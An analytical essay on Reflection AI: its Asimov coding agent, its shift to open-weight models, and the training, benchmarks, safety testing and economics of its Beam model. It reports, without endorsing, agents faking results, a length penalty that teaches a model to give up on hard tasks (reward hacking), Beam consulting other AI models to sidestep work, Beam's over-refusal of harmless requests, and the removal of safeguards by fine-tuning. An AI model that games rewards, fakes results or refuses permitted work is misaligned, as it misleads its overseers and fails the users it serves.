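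According to the summary, he also compared the coding assistants of the time to cruise control, since the engineer still did most of the work. Reflection wanted to build the equivalent of an autonomous vehicle, an agent that would handle a task such as a security patch or a migration from start to finish.

*Partnering with Reflection*, an announcement by Reflection investor Sequoia Capital, was more modest about the first version. It described agents that would handle well-defined tasks from an engineering team's backlog, such as refactoring old code and writing tests, but would not be all-round software engineers.

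The larger claim was that an agent that solved autonomous coding would unlock superintelligence in general. This is hard to reconcile with Laskin's statement to Manifold in the same month that reinforcement learning ties a model to its training environment. If he is right about that, a model that masters code should be excellent at programming but not at much else.

The best reply is that code can operate almost any software. The notes to The MAD Podcast list a segment on coding as "Hands, Legs & Brain for AI". An agent that can write code could do a company's accounts or run a physics simulation in the same environment, with the same tools. Code would therefore give the agent hands and legs, but it would still have to judge whether the accounts were right, and it can't learn that from a coding test.

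According to Summify, Laskin also said that the most important evaluations happen with real customers, and that companies should work with those customers to develop both the abilities and the safety of their agents. Customers bring problems that no benchmark contains, but they mostly notice failures that get in their way. They would struggle to catch an agent that fakes a result convincingly, and they have little reason to care about harm to other people. Customer testing can supplement outside testing like METR's, but it can't replace it.

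He also worried that a few companies would keep their most capable coding models for themselves and release weakened versions to everyone else, and he promised that Reflection's customers would get the same models it used itself. The worry was reasonable, since Anthropic's public models, for example, block some work in biology and cybersecurity. But those blocks exist to prevent misuse, and giving customers the same models doesn't solve that problem.

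### An oracle for one organisation

"Superintelligence" normally means a system that far outperforms people at nearly everything, but by July 2025 Laskin was using the word in a narrower sense. According to the MAD Podcast's notes, he thinks superintelligence becomes a tractable engineering problem when limited to a single company, as an oracle that knows every code repository, ticket and passing remark as well as the best engineer does. No Priors says in its episode description that superintelligence in an academic sense has already arrived, and that Laskin wants the next step to focus more on users and their problems.

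The new definition is partly sensible, because a company can check whether an answer about its own systems is right, while no one can make a similar check for superintelligence in general. But remembering everything a company has written down makes a system superhuman in memory, not necessarily in reasoning. The definition also described the product that Reflection launched that week.

TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on Asimov* (2025), a summary of Laskin's TBPN appearance, reports his argument that coding agents started every session with no memory of the codebase. He also argued that training on olympiad problems gave no reason to expect ability in real mathematics, so companies should train on real work instead. According to the summary, he said that reinforcement learning for theoretical physics would need a simulation of what working physicists do, that few experts could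 help build one, and that no company was trying. Four months earlier, he had named physics as one of the fields that might change first.

### How Asimov worked

Reflection launched Asimov on 16 July 2025 as an agent that answers engineers' questions about their company's code. Reflection AI's *Introducing Asimov* describes the design:

1. Asimov takes in the code, architecture documents, GitHub discussions and chat history.
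2. When an engineer asks a question, many small agents called retrievers, which can read very long inputs, look for relevant material.
3. One larger reasoning agent, the combiner, reads the much shorter collection of findings and writes the answer.
4. Engineers can add facts that nobody wrote down by telling Asimov to remember them, and the company controls who may do this.

Answers cite the files, threads and code changes they rely on. The system runs inside the customer's own cloud account, so the code stays there.

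The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system selects snippets of text before the model starts to reason. The MAD Podcast's notes quote Laskin comparing RAG to exploring a jungle with a flashlight. According to Reflection AI's documentation, Asimov uses long context windows instead. Its retrievers still gather material, but language models read it and decide what is relevant.

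Accounts of Asimov's underlying models differ. Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI Launches Asimov* says the first release used third-party models while Reflection trained its own. The Decoder's *Reflection unveils Asimov* says it used open-source models that Reflection had trained further with reinforcement learning, using human-annotated and synthetic data but no customer data. Both accounts can be true if Reflection started from someone else's open models.

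### The 70% claim

Reflection AI justified the product by claiming that engineers working in large codebases spend as much as 70% of their time on understanding and design, and just 10% on writing code. Its announcement cites two studies, both of which predate language-model coding assistants.

The 70% comes from *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, by Minelli, Mocci and Lanza. They recorded 18 developers for about 197 hours in Pharo, a programming environment for the Smalltalk language. They counted pauses of between one second and five minutes in typing or mouse movement as understanding code, and treated longer pauses as time away. Four minutes spent looking at a phone could therefore count as understanding, as the researchers acknowledge. On average, understanding took 69.85% of the time and editing 4.9%. More than half of the sessions came from one person, and the participants were working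 on personal projects whose size the researchers didn't know.

*Measuring Program Comprehension*, by Xia, Bao and colleagues, is the better study. It followed 78 professionals on seven projects at two Chinese outsourcing companies for a total of 3,148 hours and found that understanding code took about 58% of their time. Glamorous Toolkit's *Developers spend most of their time figuring systems out* points out that the study counts another 24% separately as navigation, which one could reasonably add to the 58%.

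Laskin's company was right that engineers spend most of their time figuring things out, even if the 70% figure is unreliable. But that doesn't mean Asimov could save most of that time. In the study by Xia and colleagues, developers did nearly half of this work in a web browser, most commonly to search for solutions to technical problems. A general chatbot can help with that without access to the company's chat history.

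### The evaluation, and what became of Asimov

Reflection tested Asimov by having maintainers of large open-source projects compare answers without knowing which product had written them. It reported that they preferred Asimov's answers 60 to 80% of the time. Sequoia Capital names the rivals as Cursor Ask and Claude Code, which ran Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI’s autonomous coding agent Asimov learns from more than just code* (2025) and The Decoder both give 82% for Asimov and 63% for Claude with Sonnet 4. These can't be shares of the same head-to-head comparison, because they add up to 145%. Perhaps Asimov won 63% of its comparisons with Claude Code and 82% of those with another product, which would roughly fit Reflection's range, but neither article says so.

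The text of Reflection's announcement doesn't give the number of maintainers or questions either. The sample size matters most for the lower figure, since a 63% win rate is hard to distinguish from chance with fewer than about 60 comparisons.

A bigger problem is that open-source projects do most of their work in public, so the test is weak evidence of how well Asimov uses the private chats and unwritten knowledge that were supposed to set it apart. Maintainers can also prefer a wrong answer. Laskin had explained in 2024 why human preferences are a poor substitute for ground truth, but his company used them as its main evidence.

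Daniel Jackson, an MIT computer scientist whom SiliconANGLE quotes from *Wired*, called the approach promising but unproven. He was also concerned about an agent reading developers' private messages.

Reflection later recommended helpful and fairly ordinary uses for Asimov. Reflection AI's *Getting the most out of Asimov* suggests asking it to use the team's chats to write a list of frequently asked questions for new engineers, or to find documentation that no longer matches the code.

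Asimov was Reflection's main focus only briefly. Later in 2025 the company expanded from autonomous coding to general agents and began building its own large models, according to AI Engineer's *RL for Autonomous Coding*. As of July 2026, a year after its launch, Asimov was still the only product Reflection had released.

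## Since October 2025: the case for American open-weight models, and the Beam model

In October 2025 Reflection raised $2 billion at an $8 billion valuation, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Reflection had been promoting Asimov three months earlier, but now planned to train large open-weight models. TBPN Digest reports that Laskin presented the company as the "American DeepSeek".

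Reflection described this as an extension of its earlier work. According to a summary of the funding announcement on PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), Reflection had been applying its large-scale training and reinforcement learning systems to autonomous coding and would now apply them to general agents. That explains how Reflection could build a general model, but not why it would release the weights.

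Laskin's reason was the rise of Chinese open models, which he has called a "modern-day Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that set off the space race in 1957. The timing doesn't quite fit this explanation, because Reflection launched as a coding-agent company two months after DeepSeek released R1. Laskin may well have changed his mind over the following months, but Reflection also raised about 15 times as much money with the new message as it had announced in March.

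### The argument for an American open model

Laskin starts from the claim that the best open models are Chinese, and he is right. In *A powerful new model from startup Reflection is set to shake up* (Olson, 2026), Axios describes the most powerful ones as almost uniformly made in China. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the most used open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, came from four Chinese companies, followed by Nvidia. OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025), but a year later it ranked only 19th, so an American model also has to be good to attract users.

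He also says that many Western companies and governments can't use Chinese models. TBPN Digest lists legal exposure, compliance risk and doubts about where the training data came from as the reasons. Olson adds that banks and the Pentagon avoid highly capable Chinese models because of security concerns. But Marshall reports that many American companies are already adopting Chinese models because they cost less, so these barriers apply only to some customers.

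The security worry is also limited, since a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't send its data to China. The remaining risk is that training gave the model some hidden flaw or bias, which is hard to rule out for any model whose training data is private. Reflection keeps its training data private too, so the choice between its model and a Chinese one depends mostly on which developer the customer trusts.

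Dependence on China may be a better reason to want an American alternative. VentureBeat argued in early 2026 that Chinese labs had begun to shift toward proprietary products. If they stopped releasing weights, Western developers who had built on their models would get no more upgrades. But Chinese labs were still releasing strong open models that autumn.

Laskin's next premise is that organisations with valuable data want models they can run and adapt themselves. "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open," he says in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026). Olson reports that hedge funds and trading firms are eager to build systems on data they guard closely, and that a weaker open model combined with good company data can sometimes rival the most expensive closed ones. But a customer needs only a copy of the weights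 to run and adapt a model, and a developer could sell copies privately, so Laskin is wrong that ownership requires openness by definition. Publishing the weights does protect customers from being locked in, because other companies can host and improve the same model.

The premise about chips is the weakest so far. Laskin expects access to the best chips to compound into an American lead, and Reflection trained its first model on thousands of Nvidia's GB300s, among the most advanced chips available. Yet the Chinese company Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 just by training the existing model further, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3, then the leading open model. More chips surely help, but a lab with fewer can evidently still improve quickly.

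### What Reflection means by "open"

Reflection releases its models' weights but keeps its training data and full training pipelines private. Laskin defended this to TechCrunch in October 2025, saying that the weights matter most because anyone can use them, while only a handful of companies could use the infrastructure.

That is true of most users, but weights alone don't make a model open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI. The initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. News outlets, including Fortune and SiliconANGLE, have called Reflection's model open source, but Reflection's own technical report uses the more accurate term "open-weight".

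Reflection published code templates for fine-tuning its first model, Beam, along with the weights, tools for measuring how customisation changes the model, and ready-made settings for popular serving software, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). Beam's Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use, modify and sell the model. Meta's rival Muse Spark Open is more restrictive. Marshall reports that products built on it must display its name, and that companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement to sell access to it.

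Without the training data, nobody outside Reflection can check how the model came to behave as it does. For instance, they can't search the data for benchmark questions or for examples that caused unwanted behavior.

### The safety dispute

In its mission statement, which Forlini quotes, Reflection argues that open systems are safer because more researchers can find vulnerabilities and improve safeguards. The argument has some merit. Anyone can test Beam and publish the results without Reflection's approval, whereas METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers with the weights can also study a model's internal workings, an approach Laskin praised in 2024 as a way to find hidden deception.

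But the comparison with open software is imperfect. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its developers publish a fix and most users install it. Reflection could publish a safer Beam but couldn't recall the copies people already have, and anyone who wanted to misuse the old version would keep it.

Users can also remove the safeguards. Training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on examples of compliance can undo that. Deutscher reports that Reflection's tools measure how customisation changes the safety guardrails as well as the model's capabilities. This helps developers who weaken the guardrails by accident, but it doesn't stop anyone from doing so on purpose. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a stronger defence, because the model then has less to reveal.

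Monitoring is the other difficulty. A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and ban the user, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it on their own machines.

Laskin's earlier remarks about safety don't answer these objections. His claim that "safety is reliability" holds only if the user has acceptable aims. In 2025 he said companies should develop safety with their customers, but someone who downloads Beam may never have contact with Reflection.

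A better defence of Beam itself is that it added little danger, because stronger Chinese models were already available to download. This argument gets weaker the more Reflection succeeds, because if it ever releases the most capable open model, it will also make new dangerous abilities available. Z.ai has already faced this problem with GLM-5.3, and delayed releasing the weights for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. American developers have less outside pressure to do the same because, FutureSearch reports, the White House in August 2026 exempted US open-weight models from security reviews before release.

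Reflection tested Beam before releasing it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Beam's resistance to attacks and its tendency to reward hack. Another company, Irregular, tested its cyber abilities.

Reflection reports that Beam refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Failing to comply with almost one in five harmless requests is a milder form of the over-refusal that Laskin described in 2024. Reflection says no other open-weight model refuses more harmful requests among those on the Pareto frontier, which are the models that no other model beats on both measures. Any others on the frontier must therefore comply with more harmless requests than Beam does. These figures are for Beam as released, and someone determined to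 misuse it would retrain it first.

### How Reflection trained Beam

Reflection announced Beam on 5 October 2026, gave a small group early access, and released the weights on 16 October. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them, under 5%, for each token (a word or piece of a word). In this design, called a mixture of experts, each layer has many small networks, and the model sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation but not memory, because all the parameters have to be available. At eight bits each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, so a company can own Beam in Laskin's sense only if it has hardware with enough memory to hold them.

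Constantin reports that pre-training took just under four weeks on 6,144 GB300 chips and that reinforcement learning took four weeks on 10,500. That is at most 4.1 million chip-hours for pre-training and about 7.1 million for reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough, because much of reinforcement learning time is spent generating attempts, but it shows how far Reflection committed to Laskin's 2024 view that depth was the missing piece. The model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks, or at most about four minutes of one chip's time per attempt.

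Reflection penalised Beam for using unnecessary tokens. In Marshall's interview, Antonoglou said that a team that does this naively ends up with a model that learns not to solve the task. Suppose the reward is

reward = s − λT

where s is 1 for success and 0 for failure, T is the number of tokens and λ sets the size of the penalty. A model that succeeds with probability p gets p − λT on average, while one that gives up at once gets roughly zero. If an attempt costs 0.2 in penalties, the model does better by giving up on any problem it solves less than 20% of the time. Hard problems are the ones where it most needs practice, so a badly chosen penalty teaches it to avoid them. This is reward hacking again, in a lazy form. Antonoglou's remedy was a very large amount of reinforcement learning, after which the model can solve the task and stay brief. He said Beam gave up nothing in exchange, which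 is a strong claim for a company to make about its own product.

Reflection also trained more than one expert model, including one for agent tasks, and merged them using on-policy distillation. In the usual version of this method, the final model writes its own answers and an expert acts as its teacher. For each token, the training signal is

log P(teacher) − log P(student)

where the two probabilities are how likely each model was to write that token. The signal is positive when the teacher was more likely to write it. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, which partly gets around the credit assignment problem Laskin had raised on Manifold, but only once somebody has trained a good teacher.

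Two of the results relate to claims he made in 2025. Reflection saw no sign of a plateau as it increased reinforcement learning, which fits his claim that reinforcement learning curves tend to be log-linear. But this is a weak test of the claim, because the second half of a four-week run only doubles the amount of training.

The other result is some evidence against Laskin's argument that reinforcement learning ties a model to the environment it trains in. Beam got better at browsing the web even though, according to Reflection, its training included no browsing tasks. But browsing may have been close to what Beam did train on, since the technical report includes web search in its account of the agent training. Beam also learned, without being prompted to, to ask other AI models questions when it had web access, which is resourceful for some tasks but avoids the intended work in others.

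### How good Beam is, and what it costs to run

Reflection compared Beam mainly with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and reported similar scores. But Z.ai had replaced that model with GLM-5.3 in August, two months before Reflection announced Beam. PyTorchKR found that in Reflection's table, Beam trailed GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max on every reported result, and Kimi K3 on all but one. Beam also trailed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is closer to it in size, on seven of nine results.

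On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on a command line, Reflection reports scores of 80.1 for Beam and 88.3 for Kimi K3. On SWE-bench Verified, Beam scored 80.9 and Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, scored 77.6. Both are well behind Claude Fable 5, a closed model. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Beam 30 on its intelligence index, tenth among open-weight models, according to FutureSearch. The leader, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.

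So Beam is not the best open model, and it may not even be the best American one. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, the day before Beam's weights came out, and calls it the most capable open-weight model from the US.

Reflection's stronger claim is about efficiency. It says Beam matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning with three to four times less computation, though Constantin notes that the company calls this an approximation and not a measured cost. The estimate depends on two things:

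computation per task ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists GLM-5.2 with 40 billion active parameters, about 1.7 times as many as Beam. For the total to be three to four times lower, Beam must also finish with roughly half the tokens. That is plausible because Beam was trained with a token penalty, and Artificial Analysis expected from early signs that it would be among the most token-efficient open models at its level. But the formula leaves out factors such as memory and the extra computation needed for very long inputs. Marshall found that Reflection also left DeepSeek out of the chart comparing scores with tokens, although Antonoglou told him that Beam compares favourably with V4.1 Flash.

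Customers pay for tokens, not computation, so they benefit from the saving only if the token price reflects it. The developer Simon Willison found almost every provider charging the same price for GLM-5.2. Marshall gives the launch price of Meta's model.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 501 billion | 23 billion | Not set at launch | Not set at launch |
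| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 40 billion | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | $1.25 | $4.25 |

If Beam needs half as many tokens as GLM-5.2, a provider could charge nearly twice as much per token for Beam and still be cheaper for each task. Reflection's own hosted service was free during its public beta, so customers couldn't yet compare the cost per task, which would matter most to them.

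### The delay and the money

Beam was late. Reflection first aimed for early 2026, according to FutureSearch, and then spent months promising a model later in the year. Laskin told CNBC that models are "kind of like rocket ships" and that big ones take time to build. His explanation is fair for a company training its first large model, though the two main stages of training took only about eight weeks. Preparation and access to chips probably account for more of the delay. The chips Reflection rents from SpaceX only became available in June.

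Reflection signed a $6.3 billion deal with SpaceX for computing power at its Colossus 2 data centre and a $1 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius. FutureSearch puts the SpaceX rent at about $150 million a month and says either side can leave with 90 days' notice. The option to leave is useful to Reflection, which has raised about $4.6 billion in total, less than the full value of the SpaceX deal. But SpaceX could also withdraw the chips at short notice.

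Laskin plans to give away the weights and cover the cost of training with paid services. The main product is what Reflection calls an AI factory, in which an institution combines Reflection's models with its own data and computing power. The first AI factory partner is Shinsegae Group in South Korea. In May 2026 Reflection also agreed to supply models to the US Department of Energy and the Department of War, five months before it released one. FutureSearch describes all these agreements as memoranda with no published price.

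FutureSearch's median forecast is that Reflection will be earning $60 million a year by the end of 2027, which would pay the SpaceX rent for 12 days. Even the top of its range, $380 million, would cover only two and a half months. FutureSearch was too pessimistic about Beam's release, which it expected in January 2027, and one large government contract could push revenue above its forecast. But open weights make the plan harder, because Apache 2.0 lets any cloud company sell access to Beam without paying Reflection. Meta's licence is designed to prevent this. Olson also reports that open-weight models account for only a small share of use by large companies, which do most of the spending.

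For now, Reflection depends on investors, and Nvidia is the most important of them. Nvidia has an $800 million stake in the company, according to *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026). It also makes the chips that Reflection rents, so some of Reflection's spending comes back to Nvidia through SpaceX and Nebius. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* makes much the same case as Laskin, that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own. Nvidia has a commercial reason to think so, because every organisation that runs its own model needs chips. It is also a competitor, since its Nemotron was the most used American open model on OpenRouter when Beam came out.

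Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report on 10 October that Nvidia and Reflection were in early talks. Nvidia might take on Reflection's staff and technology without formally buying the company, which could avoid a lengthy review. Customers would keep Beam whatever happened, because nobody can withdraw weights released under Apache 2.0. Later models would depend on what Nvidia wanted from Reflection's team, which had been competing with Nvidia's own.
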